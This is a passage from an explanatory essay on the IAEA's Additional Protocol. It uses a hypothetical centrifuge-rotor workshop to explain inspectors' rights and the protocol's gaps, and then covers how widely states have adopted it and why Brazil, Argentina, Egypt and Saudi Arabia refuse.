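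Most of the holdouts were small countries such as Nauru, Kiribati and Samoa, and the delay was probably due more to neglect than to principle. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia report that at the end of 2021 a quarter of all states with working small quantities protocols had not even named a contact person for safeguards. But Saudi Arabia, which was planning nuclear power stations, had not amended its protocol either.

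The Agency cannot compel any of these states, but it can decline to draw safeguards conclusions for them. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the Agency drew conclusions that year for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 still had the 1974 text.

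## What can inspectors do under the protocol that they could not do before?

A state that brings an additional protocol into force must tell the Agency about a good deal of work that involves no nuclear material, and must let inspectors into places they could not routinely visit before. How far these rights go depends on the kind of place, as the example of a workshop that makes rotor tubes for gas centrifuges shows.

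A rotor tube is the thin-walled cylinder that spins inside a centrifuge. It is 75 to 400 millimetres across, and its wall moves at about 300 metres a second or more. A workshop can make these tubes without having any uranium.

In 1990, a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement did not have to tell the IAEA about such a workshop. Inspectors who came to count fuel at the country's reactor had no right to look inside the workshop, even if it was next door. They could demand access only through a special inspection.

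### How the protocol attaches to the older agreement

The standard text, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), has eighteen articles and two annexes. Under Article 1, the provisions of the state's safeguards agreement apply to the protocol wherever they are relevant to it and compatible with it. If the two conflict, the protocol prevails.

The clause is short because the drafters abandoned a longer version. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a draft that would have sorted the provisions of the old agreement into four lists, according to whether they applied, applied with additions, were overridden by the protocol, or had no bearing on it. The United States asked the committee not to attempt this, so the committee did not have to review all 116 paragraphs of INFCIRC/153.

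Because a protocol supplements a safeguards agreement, a state without such an agreement cannot conclude a protocol. Once in force, the protocol lasts as long as the agreement does, which for most countries means as long as they belong to the NPT. A government therefore cannot withdraw from the protocol alone.

The Board's enforcement powers also come from the older safeguards agreement. Greece suggested that the protocol include provisions like paragraphs 18 and 19 of INFCIRC/153, which deal with urgent action and reports to the Security Council. The Secretariat usually answered such suggestions by saying that the safeguards agreement already covered the point.

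### What a state must declare

Several declarations required by Article 2 would have closed gaps that Iraq and North Korea exploited. A state must report the location, status and estimated capacity of its uranium mines and ore concentration plants, so Iraq would have had to declare its yellowcake plant at Al Qaim. A state must also provide a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it, including the building's use and, if the use does not make them obvious, its contents. A government that described a two-storey waste store as a single-storey military building would therefore be breaking the protocol even before inspectors asked to enter.

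The state reports holdings of more than ten tonnes (one significant quantity) of uranium that is not yet pure enough for the full safeguards accounts. It also reports material that the Agency has exempted from safeguards and certain wastes containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It reports its general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years once the national authorities have approved them.

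Annex I lists fifteen manufacturing activities, the first of which is making centrifuge rotor tubes or assembling centrifuges. The state must describe the "scale of operations" at each location, whether a private firm or the government runs it. The entry for a rotor tube workshop could give just an address, a product and a rough annual output, and the state need not hand over the design of the tubes. The state does not have to list a firm that makes only centrifuge bearings, because bearings are not in Annex I, but it must report any exports of bearings specially designed for centrifuges.

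The rules on research are looser than those on manufacturing. A state must describe all fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorises, controls or commissions, even if the work involves no nuclear material. For private research, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide this information, and only if the work concerns enrichment, reprocessing (extracting plutonium and uranium from used fuel) or the treatment of certain wastes. A private laboratory developing a better centrifuge rotor therefore falls under a weaker rule than a factory making rotors. The protocol does not cover private research on reactor design or fuel manufacture, or any basic science.

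States report their exports of the equipment and materials listed in Annex II every quarter, giving the quantity, the date and the intended place of use. The Agency can also ask an importing state to confirm a purchase. The first printing of the protocol limited these requests to information received under its own export clause. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1998), a page of corrections, changed this to information from "another State". The new wording appears to let the Agency ask about a sale even if the supplier has no protocol and reported it voluntarily.

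Under Article 3, a state must submit its main declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and an update by 15 May each year, even if only to confirm that nothing has changed. It must report exports within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The Agency may ask the state to clarify or expand on anything it has declared. It may also ask about activities at a specific location outside a nuclear site if it thinks they might be connected to the site.

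Some governments wanted these duties to be subject to national law. The Secretariat objected that a state could then neutralise the protocol by passing a law, and the committee rejected the proposal. A government that lacks the power to demand information from a rotor manufacturer must pass a law giving itself that power.

### Where inspectors can go

The protocol calls the new visits complementary access. In practice, "inspection" refers only to visits under the older agreement, in which inspectors check the accounts for nuclear material. Under Article 4, the Agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" try to verify the new declarations. Neither the text nor the negotiating record defines those words. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that inspectors should not check every entry in the declarations to a statistical standard, as they would for a material balance.

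Articles 4 to 6 divide places into classes, with different grounds for a visit and different duties for the state.

| Place | When the Agency may visit | If the state cannot provide access | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | On a selective basis, to assure the absence of undeclared material and activities | No exception | Look around, take swabs, measure radiation, apply seals |
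| Declared mines, and declared stores of impure uranium, exempted material or waste | On the same basis | No exception | Look around, take swabs, count and measure material, read records about it |
| Decommissioned nuclear plants | To confirm that they are out of use | No exception | The same as on a nuclear site |
| Declared factories and laboratories without nuclear material, away from a nuclear site | To resolve a question or inconsistency | The state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency by other means, without delay | Look around, take swabs, measure radiation, read production and shipping records |
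| Anywhere else the Agency specifies | To resolve a question or inconsistency | The state must make every reasonable effort, at adjacent places or by other means, without delay | Take swabs and, if these do not settle the matter, look around and measure radiation |

Several governments, including Japan, wanted to allow visits only to resolve a question or inconsistency. The committee accepted this limit only for places without declared nuclear material. Inspectors need no prior suspicion to visit a place on a nuclear site. The United States had argued for largely unrestricted rights there, so that a government could not hide work in a building beside the ones inspectors already visited.

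The Secretariat decides whether a question exists. Brazil proposed that an inconsistency had to be "significant", but the committee did not adopt the word because a state could then have contested each request by calling the inconsistency minor. South Korea's proposal to allow only questions arising from the state's own declarations and earlier visits also failed, so the Agency can act on a newspaper report, a satellite picture or information from another government.

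The Agency must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons and planned activities, whereas most routine inspections under INFCIRC/153 require a week's notice. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for other work, the Agency can cut the notice for another building there to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, which the protocol does not define. The Secretariat wanted to cover cases in which an inspector saw something puzzling and asked for an explanation and access. It told the committee that in field trials inspectors had gained access within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. Those trials took place with governments that had agreed to help, so they are better evidence of what is practicable than of what a reluctant host would do.

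The Agency must give the state a chance to explain before asking for access to settle a question, unless it thinks the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Either way, it must hear the explanation before it draws a conclusion. Visits take place in normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and state officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them. Within 60 days, the Agency must tell the state what it did. If it has raised a question, it must report the results within 30 days of establishing them.

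### The declared workshop

Suppose the government now declares its rotor workshop, on an industrial estate, which makes 3,000 tubes a year for the country's enrichment plant. The declaration alone does not entitle the Agency to visit. But if inspectors at the plant learn that it has been receiving only 2,000 tubes a year, they have an inconsistency between the declaration and what they found.

The Agency asks for an explanation. Perhaps a thousand tubes a year fail their tests and are scrapped, which is possible because the tubes are hard to make. If the Agency is not satisfied, it gives 24 hours' notice and sends inspectors to the workshop. They can look at the machines, take swabs and read the production and shipping records. The records will probably be the most useful, because they should show how many tubes left the building and who received them.

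The owner may worry about what the inspectors will learn. Under Article 7, the state can ask for managed access for safety or physical protection, to protect commercial information, or to stop the spread of knowledge that would help someone else make a bomb. Germany pressed for the last ground with centrifuges in mind. It told the committee that its agreement with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands to keep centrifuge technology secret was one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever taken.

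Staff at the workshop might cover the machine that forms the tubes and hide the exact dimensions while inspectors count the finished tubes and compare the total with the records. The state can tell the Agency in its declaration that it may want such arrangements, but it keeps the right to them even if it does not.

The state decides which details are commercially sensitive. But the arrangements may not prevent the Agency from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the place, or to resolve its question. Greece wanted the text to state that the Agency judges what is necessary. The chairman thought this was unnecessary because it was already generally understood. An uncooperative state could still exploit the omission, though the negotiating record would weaken its case.

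The committee also refused to let states invoke "classified" information or "national security". The Netherlands objected that a government could label whatever it liked as classified. The refusal was sensible, because a government hiding a weapons programme would probably also classify it.

The Agency's rights would be stronger if the workshop stood on the enrichment plant's site. Inspectors could then visit without having to cite an inconsistency, possibly at two hours' notice, and the state could not offer records instead of access. This gives the state, which draws the site boundary under Article 18, a reason to draw it narrowly. However, the definition of a site also covers installations located with the plant that provide or use essential services, including buildings associated with Annex I activities. The Agency could use that wording to challenge a boundary drawn to exclude the workshop.

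### The hidden workshop

If the government leaves the workshop out of its declaration, the omission is a breach, whereas in 1990 it would have been lawful. If another government tells the Agency that a supposed bicycle factory makes rotor tubes, the Agency can question whether the declaration is complete and ask to visit the factory under Article 5.c.

At an undeclared place, inspectors begin with location-specific environmental sampling, in which they may collect swabs and samples of air, water, soil or plants. Work with uranium sheds tiny particles that settle on ledges, in ducts and in floor cracks, and a thorough cleaning can miss some of them. Laboratory staff search each swab for these particles and measure the proportions of their isotopes with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass.

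A single microscopic particle can show whether uranium has been enriched. A sphere of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across contains more than ten billion uranium atoms. In natural uranium, about 0.7 per cent of them, or some ninety million, are uranium-235. If the proportion is 20 per cent, somebody has enriched the uranium. The result can reveal work that ended years earlier and equipment that is no longer there. In Iran, the IAEA (2023) found particles of processed uranium at three undeclared places and asked the government to explain them.

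Inspectors cannot tell from particles alone who left them or how much material was present, and the particles may have arrived on second-hand equipment. To guard against mistakes and disputes, the Agency takes three samples: one for itself, one for the state and one as a control.

Sampling has a more basic weakness at the rotor workshop. If no uranium ever entered the building, the swabs will be clean even if the staff make centrifuge rotors there. Inspectors might find uranium particles if the workshop tested its rotors with uranium gas or repaired used ones, but a careful government would do that work elsewhere.

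Article 6 lets inspectors at a hidden workshop look around and use radiation detectors if their samples do not resolve the question. Read literally, the rule makes them wait for the laboratory results before a proper visual check, and by then the owner could have moved the machines. Inspectors taking swabs will notice a row of metal tubes in front of them, but they have fewer rights there than in a declared workshop, where they may look around immediately and read the production records. The drafters wanted to limit intrusion into private premises, but the limit also helps a government that hides its workshop.

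The protocol also provides, in Article 9, for wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors would collect air, water, soil or vegetation at many points to find traces of a secret plant whose location they do not know. They may not use it until the Board has approved the technique and its procedures and the Agency has consulted the state. The Board has not yet given that approval. European governments doubted that the technique would be useful where borders are close and a river may carry traces from several countries' plants. It would also not find the rotor workshop, which releases nothing nuclear into the air or water.

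### When the state refuses

The protocol allows a government to say that it is unable to provide access to a workshop away from a nuclear site, perhaps because the owner objects and a court will not order entry. The government must then make "every reasonable effort" to help in another way, such as bringing the shipping records to the inspectors or arranging for them to take samples in the yard next door. Australia had wanted the protocol to require "all possible measures". The United States and others accepted the weaker phrase because they thought it carried considerable legal weight, and the chairman summed it up as a serious obligation.

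If the government simply refuses, or offers nothing useful instead, it breaks the protocol. The sequence from there is much the same as it was for North Korea in 1993:

1. The Director General reports the refusal to the Board.
2. The Board can declare access essential and urgent under paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153.
3. If the state still refuses, the Board can report under paragraph 19 that the Agency is unable to verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. Alternatively, it can find the state in non-compliance under the Statute. Either way, the matter goes to the Security Council.
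4. The Council can urge the state to cooperate, or use Chapter VII of the UN Charter to order access or impose sanctions. It can also do nothing, and any of its five permanent members can veto a binding resolution.

The Agency can also demand a special inspection, since the protocol does not take away any right it had before.

Paragraphs 18 and 19 are hard to apply to the rotor workshop because both concern the diversion of nuclear material, and a locked workshop does not show that any uranium is missing. The Board would have to reason that a state making centrifuge rotors probably intends to use them to enrich uranium, and that without an answer from the state the Agency can't tell whether it has declared all its uranium. That argument is good, but a government sympathetic to the accused state could contest it. A finding of non-compliance based on the breach of the protocol itself would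 be more direct.

Well before the Board acts, the Agency can withhold the "broader conclusion", its annual finding that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. This penalty is lighter than a referral to the UN Security Council and does not require a vote.

The protocol has therefore changed the early steps of the process more than the last ones. The Agency can now ask for a clarification, then a sample, then a visit, without first accusing the government of anything. But if the government still refuses access at the end, the Agency cannot force entry.

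### Inspectors, lists and early application

Short-notice inspections are of little use if inspectors must wait two months for permission to enter the country. INFCIRC/153 required a state to accept an inspector before the Agency could designate that person for the state. Under Article 11 of the protocol, the designation takes effect unless the state rejects the inspector within three months of being told of the Board's approval. A state can still reject individual inspectors, but it can no longer block them by failing to reply. Article 12 requires the state to issue any necessary visa within a month of a request, and the visa must allow multiple entries and be valid for at least a year.

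Article 16 lets the Board change the two annexes without any state ratifying the change, but it has been less useful. Mayhew (2022) points out in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* that the Board had not used this power in 25 years. The export list was already borrowed in 1997. It came from a voluntary reporting scheme that relied on a list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, which spared governments from negotiating a new one. The possible gaps that Mayhew examines include electrorefiners, which use an electric current to separate metals from spent fuel.

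Governments have not yet set up the working group of experts that must advise the Board before the annexes can be updated. In 2005 the Board created an advisory committee on safeguards with a two-year mandate, and one proposal was for the committee to consider updating the annexes. It met six times and agreed on no recommendations. Mayhew notes that many saw it as a political exercise rather than a technical one. Because updating the annexes does not require ratification, the change did not need about 140 separate national decisions, but it still needed the Board's support.

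Under Article 17, a state may choose to have the protocol take effect on signature, or only when it notifies the Agency that it has met its constitutional requirements, which often means a vote in parliament. While it waits, it may declare that it will apply the protocol provisionally. It would then have to list a rotor workshop, for example, in its declaration, and inspectors could ask to visit the workshop before parliament had voted.

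Provisional application is legally binding, but a state can leave it more easily than a protocol in force. Under the general law of treaties, the state can normally end it by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party. Voluntary application is weaker still, because it rests on a political promise that the government can withdraw. Iran signed its protocol in December 2003 and at first applied it voluntarily.

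### What the protocol leaves out

The protocol gives inspectors less freedom than they had in Iraq after 1991. They need a specific question before they can visit a place away from nuclear sites and declared nuclear material. The activities listed in Article 6 do not include interviewing staff or making a general search of files or computers. At the declared rotor workshop, inspectors may read production and shipping records relevant to safeguards, but they have no right to go through the engineers' correspondence.

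The gap is widest for weapon design. Article 18 defines the research that a state must report, and every item in the definition concerns producing or using nuclear material, or treating the waste. Annex I has a similar focus. Mayhew recounts that Richard Hooper, an IAEA official, told the committee the annex was meant to cover all known ways of obtaining nuclear material and the signs of each. Delegates discussed adding beryllium, boron-10 and tritium, which all have uses in weapons, but none of the three is on the list. Hooper thought the case for tritium was the strongest, because its existence showed that there was nuclear material somewhere.

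A team could therefore model a warhead on computers across the road from the workshop, and Article 2 would not require the government to declare it. An inspector who saw a warhead drawing at the workshop would not have to ignore it, and the Agency could ask whether the state had declared all its nuclear material. But the Agency could not demand entry to an office merely because it suspected people there were designing a bomb. It would need to connect the office to nuclear material or to something the state had to declare.

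This limit follows from the Agency's main task of verifying what happens to nuclear material. It also reflects a judgement that material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain and the easiest to detect. The drawback is that a country can do much of the design work before it makes any material, as South Africa did.

### The narrower protocols

The five nuclear-weapon states chose their own terms. Their protocols differ widely in what the state must report and how much access they allow, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014).

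The United States accepted the most. The NRC's *Additional Protocol*, a guide from the American nuclear regulator, describes the American protocol, in force since January 2009, as nearly identical to the model except for a national security exclusion. Article 1.b allows the government to exclude any application that would give the Agency access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to related places and information. The U.S. Code goes further and forbids officials to declare any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or to open one to IAEA inspection under the protocol.

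An American workshop making rotors for a commercial enrichment plant would therefore normally face the same rules as a German one. If it made them for a defence programme, the government could exclude it from the protocol entirely. Managed access does not go that far, because it must still let the Agency answer its question about the site. The American protocol also allows managed access on national security grounds, which the committee had refused to include in the model protocol. The exclusion is defensible for a state that may lawfully possess nuclear weapons, but the same clause would have let Iraq exclude its entire secret programme in 1990.

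Britain reports less because its current protocol (UK government, 2024) requires it to declare Annex I manufacturing only where the work has links with fuel-cycle operations in a non-nuclear-weapon state. For example, Britain must declare a rotor workshop that supplies a plant in Germany, but not one that supplies only a British plant. The protocol applies a similar test to uranium mines. France's protocol also focuses on links with non-nuclear-weapon states. Russia and China limited theirs to their dealings with these states, as they had indicated during the negotiations.

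These protocols make more sense as sources of information about other countries. The Agency wants to know, for example, whether a British firm is helping somebody else build an enrichment plant.

India, which is outside the NPT, cut the most from the model protocol. The draft put to the Board in the IAEA's *The Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements and of Additional Protocols* (2009) contains nine articles, half the number in the model. India reports exports of listed equipment and of certain uranium and thorium. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Approves India Additional Protocol* lists the omissions, which include reports on research, imports and uranium mining, and any provision for complementary access. India also added a clause saying the protocol must not hinder its use of material, equipment or technology outside its safeguards agreement. It brought the protocol into force in July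 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *India's Additional Protocol comes into force* (2014).

The protocol therefore does not affect an Indian rotor workshop that supplies only Indian plants, whether civilian or military. If the workshop sells tubes abroad, India must report the sale, including where the buyer intends to use the tubes, within 60 days of the end of the quarter. If the buyer's country has a full protocol, the Agency can ask that country to confirm the delivery, and can request a visit if its answer does not match India's report.

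## Which states have accepted the protocol, and why have others refused?

Most states have accepted the protocol, but slowly. Iraq admitted its secret programme in July 1991, and the Board approved the model text nearly six years later, in May 1997. The fiftieth protocol came into force in April 2004 and the hundredth in 2010. By September 2026 the total had reached 144 states, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a research and advocacy group in Washington. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which runs its own nuclear inspections in the EU, is also a party.

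| Date | States with a protocol in force (approximate) | New protocols per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | 18 | 5 (since May 1997) |
| End of 2003 | 38 | 7 |
| End of 2010 | 104 | 9 |
| End of 2015 | 127 | 5 |
| End of 2020 | 136 | 2 |
| September 2026 | 144 | 1 to 2 |

Part of the surge after 2003 came on 30 April 2004, when the fifteen countries then in the European Union brought their protocols into force. This took the total past fifty.

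The 144 states that have accepted the protocol include the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose protocols are narrower than the model. That leaves about 138 states with the full text, or 76 per cent of the roughly 182 with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Most of the other 44 or so are small countries with little or no nuclear material, and some of them have signed a protocol but never ratified it. A handful matter much more. Brazil enriches uranium, Argentina has run power reactors for decades, Egypt is building its first, and Saudi Arabia wants to enrich. Syria once built a reactor in secret. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 and has applied it for two periods, but has never brought it into force.

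### Why states joined

A country with a large nuclear industry can expect fewer routine inspections in return for joining, once the Agency has reached the broader conclusion about it. Japan and Canada, which have many declared plants, both had protocols in force by the end of 2000. A country without a nuclear plant gets no such benefit, and the protocol mostly gives it another report to send to the Agency every year. That may be why the last few dozen countries are joining so slowly.

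Other governments that accepted the protocol had a reputation to repair. South Africa concluded its protocol in 2002, nine years after admitting that it had built nuclear weapons. Libya signed in March 2004, less than three months after it publicly gave up its nuclear weapons programme.

Suppliers of nuclear goods also applied pressure, and Australia, which has the world's largest known uranium resources, went furthest. Its foreign ministry, DFAT, describes a protocol as a precondition for supplying Australian uranium to any state. The Department of Industry's *Australia's nuclear material export obligations* counts 25 cooperation agreements, covering 43 countries and Taiwan, and says these partners must have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol. But Australia has had a nuclear agreement since 2015 with India, which has no comprehensive safeguards agreement and whose protocol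 gives inspectors no complementary access.

The Australian rule probably persuaded few governments to join. Japan, South Korea and the European countries that buy Australian uranium had other reasons to join, and a government that objected to the protocol could buy uranium elsewhere.

The United States had more to offer, because American companies need a nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement, before they can sell reactors and fuel to another country. But American law has never made the protocol a firm condition of these agreements. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States concluded agreements with Argentina and Brazil soon after the model text appeared, without asking either for a protocol. India also had no protocol when it negotiated its agreement. By 2011 some members of Congress wanted to require one from every new partner (Congressional Research Service,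 2011).

Congress took a step in that direction in a defence act for 2020. Every 123 agreement goes to Congress with an official assessment of whether it could help the partner build a bomb. The act bars the executive branch from submitting that assessment for a country without a protocol. The president can waive the restriction but has to send Congress a report justifying the decision (Congressional Research Service, 2026), which makes it embarrassing to go without a protocol.

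### Why suppliers never made it a general condition

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of exporting countries, was the obvious place to set a common rule, because no exporter would lose sales by insisting on the protocol if all the others did too. In June 2011 the group's 46 members met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands and revised their guidelines on exports for enrichment and reprocessing, as Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich recount in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*. Under the new text, which the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012) reprinted, suppliers should authorise such exports only if the buyer has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, or qualifies in another way that the text provides.

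The exception exists because of Brazil and Argentina. Both belong to the group, which decides by consensus, and neither would sign a protocol. Since the early 1990s they have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency, ABACC. They also have a joint comprehensive safeguards agreement, the Quadripartite Agreement, whose four parties are the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), a 2008 draft would have accepted a regional arrangement in place of the protocol if it achieved "the same objective", meaning confidence that a country's nuclear programme was peaceful.

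The final text dropped that test. A buyer without a protocol qualifies if it is implementing appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA, which may include a regional arrangement that the Board has approved. The guideline allows this "pending" a protocol, which suggests that the buyer will eventually sign one, but it sets no deadline. The Brazilian government welcomed the decision, which it said recognized the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the protocol.

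South Africa already had a protocol, yet by 2009 its representatives were the main objectors to making one a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology (Pretorius, 2013). A government can evidently accept inspections willingly and still object to suppliers making them compulsory.

Even without its exception, the 2011 rule would have had little effect on most nuclear trade. It covers enrichment and reprocessing technology, which suppliers seldom sell, but not ordinary power reactors or their fuel. Russia is building four reactors for Egypt, which has no protocol. Saudi Arabia has asked companies from Russia, China, France and South Korea to bid for its first two reactors. An exporter that alone insisted on the protocol would risk losing a contract worth billions of dollars to a competitor. The guidelines are also not legally binding, so the group could not punish a member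 that ignored them.

### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil argues that the protocol is unfair. Its national report to the 2015 NPT Review Conference (United Nations, 2015) noted that the country's constitution already forbids non-peaceful nuclear activity. The report said that countries which have renounced nuclear weapons should not face new restrictions in the name of non-proliferation, and that any stronger verification had to be considered together with the nuclear-weapon states' duty to disarm. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy had already ruled out any addition to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament.

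Brazil also has secrets to protect. Its navy developed the country's centrifuges and is working on a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 Brazil quarrelled with the Agency over how much of the centrifuges inspectors could see. Managed access is meant to protect such secrets during inspections, but a government that has to negotiate it visit by visit may not find it very reassuring.

The complaint about disarmament is fair, since the nuclear-weapon states promised in the NPT to negotiate towards it and still have their arsenals. It is less clear what Brazil achieves by refusing the protocol. The nuclear-weapon states have not offered to disarm if Brazil signs, and its refusal denies its neighbours, as much as the United States, assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear activities. Brazil can reply that Argentina, the neighbour with most reason to worry, already sends inspectors through ABACC.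 This is a good answer for declared material, but ABACC is mainly an accounting agency and could miss an undeclared plant, as the IAEA did in Iraq.

Argentina's refusal is harder to explain by its own interests. Costa's dissertation on the two countries' nuclear diplomacy between 1995 and 2008 finds that from the 2000s Brazil sought technological autonomy and international status, while Argentina sought export markets. An exporter has more to gain from a spotless reputation, and Argentina has sold research reactors abroad, including one to Australia. But it shares a safeguards agreement with Brazil, and it has probably refused in large part because signing alone would strain a partnership that ended decades of nuclear rivalry.

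Neither Argentina nor Brazil had changed its position by the autumn of 2026. The committee that oversees the Quadripartite Agreement held its twenty-third meeting in Buenos Aires on 17 October 2025, according to the Spanish-language site ENULA (2025). The Arms Control Association says that the United States still encourages both countries to adopt a protocol.

### Egypt

Egypt said in a speech that it would not sign the protocol because signing was voluntary, and especially because Israel had not even joined the NPT. Daily News Egypt's *Egypt refuses to sign additional UN nuclear protocols for stricter inspections* reports the speech, which a deputy foreign minister gave on behalf of Ahmed Aboul Gheit, foreign minister from 2004 to 2011.

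Egypt's demands have stayed much the same. In September 2025 its foreign ministry again called for every country to join the NPT and for all nuclear plants in the Middle East to come under IAEA safeguards, according to Ahram Online's *Egypt renews call for ME free of nuclear weapons* (2025). Egypt wants Israeli concessions in return for signing the protocol. Israel has conceded nothing in some twenty years, but refusing to sign has done Egypt little harm, since it still got its Russian reactors.

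### Saudi Arabia and the American substitute

Saudi Arabia's representative told a preparatory meeting for the 2026 NPT Review Conference that "we reject additional conditions outside the framework of the NPT", according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia reaffirms right to peaceful nuclear energy under NPT framework* (2025). Just Security mentions a more specific worry, that inspectors could claim a right to enter sensitive government or cultural sites. This worry has some basis, since complementary access is not limited to nuclear sites.

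Saudi Arabia has accepted somewhat more scrutiny. It has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009, but a small quantities protocol suspended most of the agreement's requirements. The kingdom gave up that exemption in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*.

For more than a decade, American negotiators asked Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. The Trump administration dropped both demands. The two energy ministers signed a 123 agreement in July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress on 24 August (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). After a two-year joint study, the two governments could agree to build an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. The Arms Control Association reads the text as allowing such a plant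 to enrich to 5 per cent if it used American technology, and to 20 per cent after a further study.

In place of the protocol, the United States and Saudi Arabia wrote a bilateral safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out. Much of it copies the protocol, including the rules on building descriptions, ten-year plans, environmental samples and short-notice visits. But inspectors have these rights only at "covered sites", where the joint work takes place.

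Inspectors would have much the same access to a centrifuge-rotor workshop on a covered site as under the protocol, but the bilateral agreement would not cover a workshop that Saudi engineers built in another city without American help. If inspectors could not settle a question at a covered site, Washington, Riyadh and the Agency would consult immediately, but the Arms Control Association doubts that Saudi Arabia would have to open any other place. It also thinks that purely Saudi uranium mining would be exempt. Just Security had suggested such an arrangement as a fallback, provided it let the Agency investigate undeclared activities, but the agreement copies the protocol's procedures without granting that power.

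The administration considers the substitute adequate, and supporters of the deal argue that Russia or China would otherwise help Saudi Arabia with fewer safeguards. That argument is reasonable for reactors, which both countries would gladly sell, but weaker for enrichment. As the Arms Control Association points out, neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, despite existing nuclear ties, and the 2011 guideline advises against doing so. The guideline also applies to the United States, but the administration's unclassified assessment does not discuss how the deal conflicts with it.

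*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, predicts that the agreement will enter into force later that month, although the new Democratic majorities in Congress could make it hard to carry out. President Trump has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel, but the agreement's text contains no such condition.

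The IAEA's Board must still approve the safeguards agreement before any joint work begins. The rule against leaving out parts of the model protocol does not apply, because the new document is not an additional protocol. But if the Board approves it, other governments that dislike the protocol will be able to ask for this shorter text instead.

### Syria

Syria refused the protocol under Bashar al-Assad, whose government has since fallen. His government had an obvious motive for keeping inspectors out, since it had been building an undeclared reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. The IAEA Board of Governors found Syria in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in 2011.

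Syria's new government has been far more open. In July 2026 it told the Agency that it had found several tons of undeclared nuclear material, and it let inspectors see the site (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). On 9 September the Board took Syria's non-compliance off its agenda (Jairoudieh, 2026, *IAEA board removes Syria nuclear non-compliance item from agenda*). At the same meeting the European Union urged Syria to bring a protocol into force "without delay" as a way to rebuild confidence (EEAS, 2026, *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)*).

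Syria has so far shown that a cooperative government can give inspectors what they need without a protocol. The EU's request still makes sense, because a later government could withdraw voluntary access at any time but could not leave a protocol so easily.

### Voluntary, or the standard?

Egypt and Saudi Arabia are right that the NPT does not mention the protocol. Their critics reply that the treaty does not limit inspection to what it was in 1971. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards in accordance with "the Agency's safeguards system", which, the critics say, now includes the protocol. An Australian government submission to the Parliament of Australia calls the protocol the new standard to which states should adhere. Australia is not a neutral source, because it helped to negotiate the text and was the first country to ratify it.

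The legal argument that states must conclude a protocol is weak. Article III of the NPT leaves the details of safeguards to an agreement between each state and the Agency, and its reference to the Agency's safeguards system does not require a state to sign a second agreement. In 1997 the Director General also invited states to conclude protocols, which suggests that they had a choice. Member governments have since confirmed this reading. The 2010 NPT Review Conference encouraged all states to bring a protocol into force but did not require it. Resolutions of the IAEA's General Conference describe concluding a protocol as a sovereign decision, and add that a protocol is a legal obligation once it is in force.

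"Standard" can also mean the level of inspection that the Agency needs before it will vouch for a country. In that sense, the protocol has been the standard for years, because the Agency does not draw the broader conclusion for a state without one. The Arms Control Association similarly calls the protocol the internationally accepted best practice, although the law does not require it. Brazil can therefore refuse the protocol, but the Agency can then say less about Brazil than it does about Japan.

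A standard like this depends on powerful governments continuing to ask for it. The United States did more than anyone to spread the protocol. If it now sells nuclear technology to a country that has refused the protocol, and whose crown prince has said it would get a nuclear bomb if Iran did, other suppliers will find it harder to insist on the protocol in their own deals.

### Do the states that most need inspecting stay out?

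A government that plans to cheat has a reason to avoid optional inspections, and the record seems to support this. Since 1991 the Board has found six states in non-compliance (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), none of which had a protocol in force at the time.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The first three findings date from 1991 to 1993, when there was no protocol to join. That leaves Libya in 2004, Iran in 2005 and again in 2025, and Syria in 2011. Protocols were also less common then. Among states with comprehensive agreements, roughly 75 per cent had no protocol in force when the Board ruled on Libya, 57 per cent when it first ruled on Iran, and 38 per cent when it ruled on Syria. If protocols had nothing to do with cheating, the chance that all three states would lack one was about

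$$0.75 \times 0.57 \times 0.38 \approx 0.16$$

or one in six. The count also depends on the Board's choices. In 2004 South Korea, whose protocol had just come into force, disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium in secret experiments. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance.

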